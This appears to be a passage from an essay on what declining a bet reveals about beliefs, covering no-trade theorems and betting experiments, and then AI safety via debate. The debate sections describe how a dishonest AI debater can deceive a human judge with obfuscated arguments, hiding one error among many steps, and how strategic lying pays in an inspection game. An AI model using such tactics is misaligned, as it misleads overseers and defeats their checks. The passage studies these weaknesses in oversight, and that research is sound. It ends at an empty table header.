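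This could matter in oversight, where many important claims are unlikely. An AI system that sees a 5% chance of a serious security flaw might refuse to sell a contract on the flaw at 0.08, because the buyer may have found it. An overseer who assumed the buyer knew nothing would conclude the system put the risk above 8%.

### When each side knows something

Bob may also worry about what Alice knows. Morris studied two people who start with different credences and then each receive a private clue. An outsider sets the price, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept. In the main example, a clue is a number s between 0 and 1 that multiplies the odds on the claim by s/(1 − s). A clue of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and a higher one raises them.

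Suppose Alice begins at 75%, Bob begins at 25%, and the price is 0.5. If Alice ignored what Bob might know, she would buy whenever her clue was above 0.25, since her credence would still be over a half. But each has to allow for the other's caution, so Alice buys only if her clue is at least 0.5, and Bob sells only if his is at most 0.5. Bob's willingness to sell divides Alice's odds by three, so she needs a credence of 75% before she will bet at even odds. The λ model gives the same threshold if the chance that Bob knows the answer is two thirds.

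Alice and Bob must disagree strongly to bet at all. In this example, her initial odds must be more than four times his, whatever the price of the bet. If she begins at 60% and he begins at 40%, her odds are only 2.25 times his, so even a very encouraging clue will not lead to a bet. In Morris's model, people who begin with the same credence never bet with each other, which is the situation no-trade theorems describe.

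Morris also found that a better price can make someone less willing to bet. In a second example, Alice starts with a credence of 5/6 and Bob with 1/2. Each clue is either good or bad, and it is right two times out of three. A bad clue lowers Alice's credence to 0.71. She will then buy at 0.70, refuse at 0.60, and buy at 0.55.

At a price of 0.70, Bob would sell regardless of which clue he had received, so Alice learns nothing from his acceptance. At 0.60, he would sell only after a bad clue. Two bad clues lower her credence to 0.56, which is below the price, so she refuses. At 0.55, Bob still sells only after a bad clue, but the price is below 0.56, so the bet is worth buying.

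Normally, if Alice refuses at 0.60, she would refuse at 0.70 too. Judy relies on this when she uses a series of prices to narrow down a credence, but the inference fails here. Morris shows that the usual pattern, with a single highest buying price, returns if the clues vary smoothly enough instead of taking a few distinct values.

### Caution when nobody is taking the other side

People also avoid bets with unknown probabilities when no opponent seems to be involved. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard case in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whichever colour they bet on. No single credence explains this, because if they think the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below half, they should be happy to bet on black there.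 Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

Morris asked how much of this behaviour is caution towards people who may know more. If someone offered to sell a bet on red from the second urn, a buyer would have good reason to suspect that the urn contained few red balls. But in Ellsberg's experiment people can choose either colour and either urn. Even if the person offering the choice knows what is in the urn, they would offer the same options whatever it contained, so the offer reveals nothing about the contents. Someone who still avoids the second urn may be following a habit that works well elsewhere, which is to suspect that anyone offering a bet knows something.

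Bewley had already rejected the idea that suspicion explains why people with different opinions bet so little. He found it hard to reconcile with how fond people seem to be of their own decisions. Morris replies that suspicion need not be strong. An agent only has to give some probability to the other side knowing more, and in economic life somebody usually does know more.

Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, tested whether it matters who fills the urn. The urn held 10 red balls and 20 others, black and yellow in an unknown mixture. Participants chose first between red and black, then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", with a €4 prize at stake each time. Someone who chose red and then "black or yellow" knew the chance of winning each time, first one third and then two thirds.

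For some participants, an ally filled the urn and earned whatever the participant won. For others, a rival filled it, starting with €12 and losing whatever the participant won. For a third group, the experimenters filled it, as they do in most such studies. In all, 104 people made the two choices. The share who chose the known chances both times was 23% with an ally, 48% with a rival and 57% with the experimenters. The difference between ally and rival was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference between rival and experimenters was not (p = 0.49). Many participants seem to treat the experimenter as an opponent.

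The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of suspicion, because an ally also gives people a reason to bet on a colour. Both players earn more if they guess the same one, and many pairs tried to do so, with little success. The rival also differs from the informed Bob, who sees the answer before deciding whether to bet. The rival had to fill the urn without knowing which colour the other player would favour.

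In an earlier study, the psychologists Anton Kühberger and Josef Perner (2003) asked people to imagine playing with or against the person who filled the urn. Dominiak and Duersch say the results are broadly consistent with their own analysis.

In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, Chen (2024) removed the informed party. Each of 418 participants in Zurich picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to send to everyone else. A bet on a symbol paid off if most of the other participants had picked it, so nobody, including the experimenter, knew the outcome in advance. Participants could also bet on a fair coin toss. In 14 of the 16 sessions, bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin. A second experiment, which drew from an urn filled in the same way, gave a similar result.

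This reverses the usual finding, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to unknown odds. Participants tended to bet on the symbol they had sent to others. They may have expected other people to choose as they did, which would make their chances better than even. Chen accepts that this expectation could have outweighed a small dislike of ambiguity.

Another experiment that Chen discusses points the other way. Oechssler and Roomets (2015) filled their urn using a device in which balls bounced off nails that student volunteers had hammered in without knowing what the device was for. Most participants still avoided the unknown odds, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that the instructions explicitly said the aim was to make the contents unpredictable, which may have encouraged people to avoid the urn. Fear of an informed opponent probably explains part of ambiguity aversion, but this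 experiment suggests that people may keep refusing bets even after an overseer has truthfully assured them that nobody knows the answer.

### An overseer who has already checked

The overseer can be an informed counterparty too. Suppose Judy offers an AI system bets only on questions whose answers she has already checked. This lets her settle the bets at once. Whether the system should accept them depends on how she decides which bets to offer.

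If Judy offers the same bet on every question she has checked, whatever she found, her offer gives the system no evidence about the answer. The system can then bet as though she knew nothing, just as students can answer an exam without worrying that the examiner has seen the solutions.

If Judy offers a bet only after finding that a claim is false, λ is 1, and the system should refuse at every price unless it is completely certain of its claim. It would have refused just as firmly if she had offered the bet on a true claim. Its refusals might still impress Judy as accurate, because every claim it declined to back was false.

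Her checks may also be fallible. Suppose they flag 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and she offers bets on whatever they flag. An offer then divides the odds that the claim is true by eight. A system that started with a credence of 0.9 would drop to 0.53, so it should refuse to bet at a price of 0.6.

Even a few selective offers can change the odds substantially if other offers are rare. Suppose Judy checks a random 10% of the system's claims and offers a bet whenever she finds a false one. She also offers bets on 5% of the claims she has not checked. A false claim then has a 14.5% chance of attracting an offer, and a true claim only 4.5%. The effect on the odds is the same as in the basic model with λ = 0.69, though Judy has checked only 10% of the claims. With a credence of 0.9, the system should pay no more than 0.74.

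A proper scoring rule does not remove the problem. If Judy applies the Brier penalty only to certain claims, and the system loses nothing on the others, it does best by reporting the probability that a claim is true given that she has chosen to score it. With a credence of 0.7 and a λ of 0.5, the system would report 0.54, which is an honest conditional probability but not the credence Judy meant to ask for.

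She can avoid this by choosing the questions by lottery and fixing the terms of each bet before she checks anything. The system also has to believe that she will keep to the procedure. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that she will look at the answer first and offer the bet only if the claim is false. With a credence of 0.9, it would still pay up to 0.88 for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true, so it would still accept even odds. But the same 20% chance would be just enough to make Marshall turn down his bet at 80:1.

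## No-trade theorems: when both sides should decline

As long as Bob sometimes bets without knowing the answer, a confident Alice can find prices at which betting makes sense. But suppose both bet only when they expect to gain, and would have the same credence given the same evidence. Then neither can expect to profit from a bet at any price, even if each has strong private evidence.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives an example with a coin. Alice and Bob think every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Alice gets heads, so her credence that the next toss will be heads rises to 2/3. Bob gets tails, so his falls to 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2.

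An offer to bet has the same effect. Before hearing from Bob, Alice would gladly back heads at even odds. But Bob will take the other side only if he got tails, and once she accounts for that, she expects to gain nothing.

### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Something is common knowledge between Alice and Bob if they both know it, they both know that they both know it, and so on without end. For example, if they both see something happen and see each other watching, it is common knowledge between them.

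The proof starts from a list of every possible state of the world. Alice's information divides the states into groups. She can tell which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is the true one. Bob's information divides the same states differently. The proof then takes Alice's group that contains the true state, adds every group of Bob's that overlaps it, then every group of Alice's that overlaps those, and continues until there is nothing left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the resulting set.

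Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's credence in the claim is 0.7. Then her credence is 0.7 in each of her groups within the set. Those groups make up the whole set, so someone with the same prior who knew only that the true state was in the set would also have a credence of 0.7. Bob's groups make up the same set, so if his credence were 0.4 in each of them, that person's credence would have to be 0.4. The common prior gives that person only one credence, so Alice's and Bob's cannot differ.

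This argument fails if Alice and Bob merely know each other's credences. Aumann describes four equally likely states and a claim that is true in the first and the fourth. Alice can tell whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, while Bob can tell only whether it is the fourth. In the first state, Alice's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob can't rule out the third state, where Alice would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. Their credences are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

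### From beliefs to bets

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a related result about trade, which includes betting. They make these assumptions:

- Every trader is risk-neutral or risk-averse.
- Before any private information arrives, the traders have already made every trade that would benefit some of them without hurting others. This leaves no one in need of insurance, for example.
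- They agree on how to interpret evidence: for each possible answer to the question at issue, they give the same probabilities to the clues they might see. They may still disagree about the answer.
- Each trader then receives private information and updates on it rationally. None of them had ruled out any state in advance.
- When they come to trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every trader finds it at least as good as not trading.

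Every trader is therefore indifferent between trading and not trading. If they are all strictly risk-averse, they don't trade at all. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

To see why, suppose the traders found a trade that was acceptable to all of them and strictly better for at least one. The conditions that make it acceptable are common knowledge, so before learning anything, the traders could have agreed to make that trade if those conditions arose and to do nothing otherwise. This agreement would have benefited at least one trader and hurt nobody, but by assumption no such agreement was available.

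A simpler argument works for two risk-neutral bettors with a common prior. Whatever Alice wins, Bob loses, so their expected gains over any set of states add up to zero. If it is common knowledge that neither expects to lose, both must expect to break even.

### A bet that looks good to both sides

The following game comes from experiments by Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat (2002). The game has four equally likely states, and the bet goes ahead only if both players accept it.

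| State | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Alice learns | Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +32 | −32 | a or b | a |
| b | −28 | +28 | a or b | b or c |
| c | +20 | −20 | c or d | b or c |
| d | −16 | +16 | c or d | d |

Suppose the state is c. Alice knows only that it is c or d, so she expects to gain (20 − 16)/2 = 2 points. Bob knows only that it is b or c, so he expects to gain (28 − 20)/2 = 4 points.

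On these figures, each can also predict that the other will want to bet. Bob would expect a gain in c and be certain of one in d, and Alice would expect to gain 2 points whatever she had learned. It therefore seems that neither learns anything new when the other accepts. The case for refusing starts from state a, where Bob's choice is obvious:

1. In a, Bob knows that he would lose 32 points, so he refuses.
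2. If Alice learns "a or b", she knows that Bob will accept only in b, where she would lose 28. She refuses.
3. If Bob learns "b or c", he knows that Alice will accept only in c, where he would lose 20. He refuses.
4. If Alice learns "c or d", she knows that Bob will accept only in d, where she would lose 16. She refuses.

Only Bob in state d still wants to bet, and Alice won't bet against him. In state c, both players know the state is not a. The argument still depends on what would happen in a, because in c Bob thinks the state may be b, and in b Alice would think it may be a.

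Alice's expected gain of 2 points is an average over states c and d, but the bet takes place only in states where Bob accepts. His acceptance is evidence about the state, so she has to take it into account before she decides.

Alice refuses no matter what she has learned, so Judy can infer nothing about the state from her refusal. Bob refuses in every state except d, so his refusal rules out d, one of the two states in which he would have won.

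Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, modelled two people discussing a bet before committing to it. If they share a prior, and what each can learn is common knowledge, just discussing whether the bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

In the example, suppose the state is c and both players answer sincerely, given what they know at each point. Alice accepts, as she would in any state. Bob accepts, which rules out a. Alice accepts again, which rules out b, because in b she would now know she was going to lose. Bob then knows the state is c, so he refuses.

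If Judy heard all four answers, she too could work out that the state was c and that Alice would have won. If she saw only that there was no bet, she could not tell c from any other state. But bettors may not answer sincerely, because a sincere answer can help the other side avoid a loss.

Milgrom and Stokey showed that when a market reopens after traders have received private information, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody trades but the change in prices reveals all the relevant information the traders hold between them.

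### When the two sides start from different priors

Suppose Alice and Bob have read the same evidence and neither has any private information, but Alice's credence is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.4. Both expect to gain from a bet at any price in between, and neither has to worry that the other knows more. If Alice refused to buy at 0.5, Judy could infer that Alice's credence was at most 0.5, just as if a computer had made the offer.

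If they also have private information, suspicion can keep them from betting even when they disagree sharply.

People can also start with the same credence and disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose Alice and Bob both give a program a 0.5 probability of being secure, and a public scan then finds no flaws. Alice thinks this result is four times as likely for a secure program as for an insecure one, while Bob thinks it is only twice as likely. Their credences rise to 0.8 and 0.67, so both expect to gain from a bet at 0.75. Milgrom and Stokey showed that when risk-averse traders have already made every trade that would benefit both sides, public news leads to no further trade only if they agree on how strongly it favours one answer over another.

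### Do two copies of a model share a prior?

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann saw that his own theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He thought these disagreements were inconclusive, since each person may believe the other has reasoned badly from the evidence.

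No two people have exactly the same information, but two copies of a language model come close, because they have the same training data and weights and are identical until they receive their prompts. If Judy gives one copy a program's source code and the other its test results, this difference counts as private information under the theorems. She should then expect the copies to refuse to bet against each other even if both are confident, so she should not treat a refusal as a concession.

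Copies of a model still don't fit the theory perfectly. Models usually choose words partly at random, so two copies can read the same documents and reach different conclusions. A prompt that tells one copy to defend a claim might raise its credence without giving it evidence, and training the copies separately for opposing roles could have a more lasting effect. A model whose credence changes with the wording of the question may have no stable prior to share. The theory also requires each copy to know that it is dealing with the other, and what kinds of evidence the other could have seen.

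Private information alone can't lead two rational copies with a shared prior to bet against each other. If two copies do bet, Judy should look for a mistake in reasoning, an effect of the prompts, or some reward for betting.

A shared prior can still be inaccurate. If two copies of a model picked up the same false belief in training, neither has a reason to challenge the other about it. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

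### How much discussion agreement takes

Instead of betting, the copies could pool their evidence by telling each other their credences until they agree. One exchange may not be enough. Aumann varies the coin example by giving each person four tosses. Alice gets three heads and a tail, and Bob gets three tails and a head. Their credences are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows how many tosses the other's credence is based on, so they have to revise their credences and exchange them again, possibly several times.

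Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, analyses how much communication agreement requires, with or without a common prior. For two agents and one question, the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

D + 1/(εδ)²,

where D is the number of possible states, ε is the largest difference that may remain between their estimates, and δ is the probability that they fail to come that close.

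The first term comes from constructing a common prior, so it doesn't apply to two copies that already share one. The second term, which builds on a 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, doesn't depend on D, the number of states. This can make a great difference, because D is more than a billion if a claim depends on 30 yes-or-no facts.

Nayebi also proves that with N agents and M questions, some cases require a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε), whatever method the agents use. A stricter lower limit applies to methods in which the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way and no single bit is too strong as evidence. For two agents and one question, this limit is proportional to Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures the distance between their priors and is zero if the priors are the same. These are worst cases, and many real disagreements may be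 easier to resolve. Nayebi also lists a 2025 method by Collina and colleagues that needs no common prior and works for agents with limited computing power, but has no lower limits.

All these calculations assume that the agents report honestly. Two systems that can win points from each other have a reason to misreport, and Nayebi expects that this would make agreement even harder.

### Other reasons to bet

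The no-trade theorems also assume that the two sides have no reason to bet apart from their private information. Someone who wants insurance, enjoys gambling or hopes to impress Judy has another reason. If Bob has such a reason, the λ model applies again, and Alice's refusal can indicate a low credence. If Alice would benefit from accepting, her refusal shows that her doubt or suspicion outweighed that benefit.

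A subsidy gives both sides another reason to bet, and some markets use one to attract informed traders. Suppose Judy pays Alice and Bob s points each whenever they both accept the four-state bet. If s is less than 16, all four steps of the argument still hold and neither player's choice changes. If s is between 16 and 20, the fourth step fails, because Alice comes out ahead even in d. She now accepts after learning "c or d" but still refuses after learning "a or b", so Judy can tell from a refusal that Alice learned "a or b". To get this information, Judy must be willing to pay at least 32 points in total when they bet, although without the subsidy Alice and Bob expected to gain only 2 and 4 points in state c.

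### People bet anyway

The argument for refusing also requires both players to reason through every step and to trust each other to do so. Milgrom and Stokey use a similar example to show what happens if players stop early. A naive bettor ignores the other side. A slightly more sophisticated one asks whether the other side's acceptance reveals anything, concludes that it does not, and bets.

How much Judy can infer from a refusal depends on how far Alice reasons. If Alice doesn't think about Bob, she never refuses the four-state bet. If she expects only that Bob will avoid a certain loss, she refuses after learning "a or b" and accepts after learning "c or d", so her refusal reveals what she learned. If she follows the argument to the end, she always refuses, so Judy learns nothing.

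*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) reports that Sonsino, Erev and Gilat found people kept accepting the bet even after many rounds. In the early rounds, about 20% of people in Bob's role bet in state a, where they were certain to lose, and a similar share declined in state d, where they could only win. But in most versions only about 2.4 US cents depended on each decision, so some players may not have cared.

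Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger stakes. They recruited 74 students at Caltech and UCLA, who played 25 rounds against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. Each point was worth one cent. If both players accepted, each received 35 points plus or minus the amounts in the earlier table. If either declined, they played another game worth an average of 36 points each, so players had no reason to bet just to avoid sitting out.

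The last column of the table below gives the average gain from accepting instead of declining, calculated from the betting rates with all four states equally likely.

| Role and what the player learned | Share who bet | Average gain from accepting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: a or b | 28.5% | −5.6 |
| Alice: c or d | 41.2% | −4.0 |
| Bob: a | 5.5% | −9.4 |
| Bob: b or c | 44.7% | −0.5 |
| Bob: d | 96.7% | +6.2 |

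In theory, everyone except Bob in state d should decline to bet. The players understood the obvious cases well, but many did not reason beyond them, and betting fell only slowly over the 25 rounds.

Given these rates, Judy can infer from Bob's refusal that there is a 72% chance Alice would have won. If Alice refuses, the chance that Bob would have won remains exactly 50%. The difference arises because Bob sometimes knows who would win, while Alice never does.

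In *No trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2011), buyers and sellers decided whether to trade an asset whose value depended on private information that each of them held. Theory again ruled out any trade, but they traded between 19% and 35% of the time. In an earlier version, also titled *No Trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) reported that buyers usually gained at the sellers' expense.

A taste for gambling can't explain the results in *The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2008), though it might explain some of those above. Each player privately saw their own strength, a random number between 0 and 100, and chose to fight or retreat. If either fought, the stronger player received 95 points and the weaker one 5. If both retreated, each received a safe payment, 50 points in some sessions and 40 in others. Here the safe option is the one that needs both sides' consent, so fighting amounts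 to refusing it.

In theory everyone should fight. Retreating makes a difference only if the opponent also retreats, and opponents who retreat tend to be weak. Suppose a player has a strength of 40 and opponents retreat whenever their strength is below 45, which is close to what many people did. Although a safe 50 points looks attractive because she would beat only 40% of all opponents, she should fight because she would beat almost 90% of those who retreat. If everyone reasons this way, even weaker players should fight.

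The 56 Princeton students in the experiment fought only 64% of the time when the safe payment was 40 points and 56% of the time when it was 50. They showed little sign of learning over 40 rounds. In some rounds, one player moved first and the other saw that choice before deciding. Second movers who saw their opponent retreat still retreated about 40% of the time. Some were weak enough to have reason to, but most players in the experiment retreated at strengths where fighting would have earned them more.

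### Why people accept such bets

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, propose that people correctly predict how often others will take a given action but underestimate how much those actions depend on others' private information. They call the resulting outcome a cursed equilibrium and show that it includes trades that the standard theory rules out.

In the betting experiment, Bob accepted about 45% of the time after learning "b or c" and 97% of the time in state d. A fully cursed Alice who had learned "c or d" would expect him to accept 71% of the time in either state, so she would expect to gain 0.7 points on average by accepting, when in fact she would lose 4.

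Rogers and colleagues tested two other explanations. One is that people make random errors, but fewer when an error would lose them more. The other is that they reason through a limited number of steps and assume everyone else reasons through fewer. A model combining the two fitted the betting data best. For the compromise game, Carrillo and Palfrey got the best fit by combining random errors with cursed beliefs.

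These models may still leave out something important. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015) point to high rates of losing bets in games where the players collectively lose points. They argue that limited reasoning and a dislike of losses don't adequately explain this behaviour.

Other evidence suggests that people do allow for what a counterparty may know. In *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021) found that people behaved very differently in games where one player had private information than in games where neither did. More of them accounted for the informed player's selection when the experimenters removed uncertainty about how that player would act. They also responded more strongly when selection worked against them than when it worked in their favour, which Ali and colleagues connect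 to learning.

Judy may not know whether Alice is cursed or careful. In the earlier case where Bob knows the answer 95% of the time, a careful Alice refuses even odds whether her credence is 0.9 or 0.4, while a fully cursed Alice would refuse only at 0.4. If Judy considers all four combinations equally likely, a refusal still leaves one chance in three that Alice's credence is 0.9.

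## Unchallenged claims in debate

Debaters rarely place explicit bets, but disputing a claim puts the outcome of the debate at stake. As in Christiano's scheme, judges therefore draw conclusions when a debater does not dispute a claim.

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, in which case both systems would do best by telling the truth.

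Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge may never hear about the beaches or the weather. She relies on the single line of argument that the debaters chose, and assumes that the losing side would have made a better reply if it had one.

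The debaters can narrow a dispute step by step, as in Christiano's tree-counting example. If Alice states how many primes there are below a million, she can give a count for each half of the range. Bob says which half she got wrong, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check herself.

Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which the debaters can see a photo of a cat or a dog but the judge can't. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can use his one pixel to expose the lie and win, so "not spending it is an admission that Alice is telling the truth". The inference is unusually safe here because Bob can see the pixel himself and the judge can't misread the result. If Bob had already used his pixel on something else, his silence would be much weaker evidence.

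### Conceding an objection

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe how they tested debate at OpenAI in late 2019, with people playing both sides. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one often dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of the argument. The researchers therefore drew up stricter rules:

1. Each debater supports its side with two to four short claims.
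2. Each may object to any part of the other's argument.
3. For every objection it receives, a debater either concedes or challenges. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If there are any challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides whether the latest claim is better with the objection or without it. This step is called arbitration.

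In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When asked to support this, it claims that there are five primes up to 10, and then that there are two between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects each time, until the judge only has to decide whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10. The honest debater can also ask a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which has not seen what came later, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. This prevents the dishonest debater from changing the meaning partway through.

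Under these rules, a debater can leave a claim unchallenged or concede an objection instead of debating it. If the debate ends because nobody has challenged anything, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume there are no obvious objections to the remaining claims that she would have accepted. For any conceded objection, she should assume that, if the debaters had argued about it, "it's more likely than not that you would have accepted it as valid".

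Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that it is wrong to treat an unchallenged claim as true. A challenge makes the whole debate depend on one claim, so a debater who is already winning has a reason to concede small points. Suppose Alice is honest and has a 90% chance of winning when Bob raises a minor objection. If she challenges it, the judge's ruling on that objection will decide the debate, and she has an 80% chance of winning. If she concedes, her chance of winning falls only to 85%. She should therefore concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection.

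Alice keeps an 85% chance of winning the debate if she concedes, so her concession shows only that she has less than an 85% chance of winning the dispute. The judge's instruction is safe if the objection is serious enough that conceding it leaves Alice with at most a 50% chance. But the chance she keeps also depends on how the judge interprets concessions. If the judge treats them as very damaging, Alice keeps less by conceding and will challenge more often. Barnes and colleagues point out this circularity without resolving it.

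Objections are weak evidence too. Bob has only a 10% chance of winning as things stand, so he gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success.

The judge also assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so she accepts anything they agree on. The training can work even if this assumption is false, as long as it leads her to reward honesty over any dishonest strategy. Relying on the assumption is riskier when she wants to know whether a particular claim is true, because two copies of a model can share a mistake.

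### Paying to continue a dispute

In a later version of the rules, a debater must give up a little of its score to choose the next claim to debate. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If only one is, it chooses. If both are, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends. Without this deduction, a dishonest debater could keep the debate from reaching anything the judge could check by repeatedly returning to the same question.

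Elizabeth Barnes discussed this rule online with Rohin Shah and Abram Demski, two other AI safety researchers. Barnes thought it would defeat circular arguments. For example, a debater might claim that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2, and that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8. Shah expected the rule to penalize the honest debater for exposing the circle.

Barnes replied that the judge does not trust a claim unless both debaters agree on it. The honest debater only has to state a different answer, which is free, and the dishonest one must then keep paying to defend the claim without ever reaching anything the judge can check.

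Shah asked what the judge should do if the two sides disagree and neither pays. Barnes thought the judge should ignore claims that have only circular support, and that an honest debater with a good argument would pay to present it. Demski was more worried about arguments that go on forever without repeating. Barnes expected the same rule to work there, so that a claim resting on an endless argument would lose to one with a finite argument and draw with one that had no support.

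Under this rule, Bob can disagree without betting. If he says nothing about a claim, Judy accepts it. If he gives a different answer but won't bet on it, she accepts neither, so a debater who is right but can't prove it doesn't have to concede. But Judy can't use a true claim if nobody can find a short enough argument for it. A dishonest debater can also dispute every claim without betting, which leaves the honest one to bet on each claim that matters.

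### One hidden error in a hundred steps

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob is certain that the conclusion is false but has no idea where the error is. If he challenges any particular step, he has a 1% chance of winning.

Bob declines to bet against any of the 100 steps because, at even odds, he would pay 0.5 for a contract worth 0.01 to him. But he would pay any price below 1 for a contract that pays out if the argument contains an error. These prices are consistent, because if he bought a contract against every step at 0.01 each, he would pay 1 in total and get 1 back.

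If Judy takes each refusal to mean that the step is sound, she will be right about 99 of the steps but will also accept the false conclusion.

Splitting the argument in half, as in the prime-counting example, doesn't help Bob, because he has to guess which half to challenge each time. A debater who knew where the error was could lead Judy to it in seven rounds, but Bob's chance of reaching it is still only 1%. He may be unlikely to find an error even when there are several, as Barnes and colleagues show with a similar counting problem. If 16 of 1,024 steps are wrong, each random choice of a half leaves out about half of the remaining errors, and Bob has only a 1 in 64 chance of ending up at a wrong step.

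Bob could tell Judy that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Suppose Judy thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. If she checks ten of its 100 steps at random and finds no error, the probability of an error falls only from 50% to 47%. To lower it to 10%, she would have to check 89 steps, which is most of the work that debate was meant to save her.

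Asking Bob for probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. The later debate rules let debaters give the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones are right. Bob would then give the first step 99% and the last one 0%, because if the other 99 steps are right, the last must be wrong. But the 0% is a bet that counts only if those 99 steps are right, so Judy can't settle it without checking them. If she checked only the last step, she would probably find nothing wrong and conclude that Bob had been badly mistaken.

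Arguments like Alice's are called obfuscated arguments, and number theory provides a clear example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Bob can quickly show that it isn't prime by using a standard test, and can prove that the test is reliable. Alice wants to persuade Judy that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so Alice picks a number X below the square root and makes two claims:

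- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both were true, the number would be prime. Bob knows that one of them is false, but if Alice chooses X well, he has no idea which. If he could always tell, about a thousand further halvings would lead him to the factor. Alice can say that she doesn't know which step of Bob's proof is wrong, but that one of them must be.

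Judy might side with Bob here if she knows that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. In most debates she has no such clue, and Alice can use a general method to produce these arguments. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false; otherwise the first one is. She can split each of these claims in the same way, and after seven rounds she has 128 claims, exactly one of which is false.

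The problem came up in practice when Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. The honest side believed it would, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. In later debates, Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

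Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward debaters for admitting ignorance if they could show that it was justified. For example, a debater might say that a game of Go will last too long for the debate to settle who wins, and prove it by keeping the game going. But if admitting ignorance always succeeded, debate would be useless. A debater who admits ignorance would have to convince the judge that the opponent's argument deserves less trust than a sound one of the same length. The debater's reason may be an intuition from years of solving physics problems, which is hard to put into an argument.

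Judy can still rely on some long arguments. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least 20 of the 100 steps are wrong. If it is false, checking ten steps at random would find an error about 90% of the time. If a few errors could make the conclusion false, the argument has to be short enough for her or the debaters to search thoroughly. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, is meant to relax this limit by having one side assign probabilities to the steps.

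### When checking isn't worth the cost

Bob may also stay silent because he hasn't checked the claim. Suppose Alice takes 5 points from Bob when he doesn't challenge a false claim, and he takes 15 from her when he exposes one. Checking a claim always reveals whether it is true, but it takes effort that Bob counts as a loss of 2 points.

If the claim is false, checking turns a loss of 5 points into a gain of 15, a difference of 20. Checking is therefore worth the effort only if the claim has more than a 10% chance of being false. If Bob puts the chance at 8%, he will let the claim pass without checking it.

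Alice may take advantage of this. If Bob never checked, she would always lie, and if he always checked, she would never lie and he would be wasting his effort. Economists call this an inspection game. In equilibrium, each side is unpredictable enough to leave the other indifferent. Alice lies 10% of the time, just often enough to make checking worthwhile, and Bob checks 25% of her claims. A lie then gains her 5 points three-quarters of the time and loses her 15 the rest of the time, so on average she gains nothing.

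On average, Judy hears an objection to 2.5 out of every 100 claims. Of the 97.5 claims that Bob doesn't challenge, 7.5 are false. Bob's silence therefore lowers the probability that a claim is false only from 10% to 7.7%.

| Cost of checking | Penalty for an exposed lie | Claims that are false | Claims Bob checks | Unchallenged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
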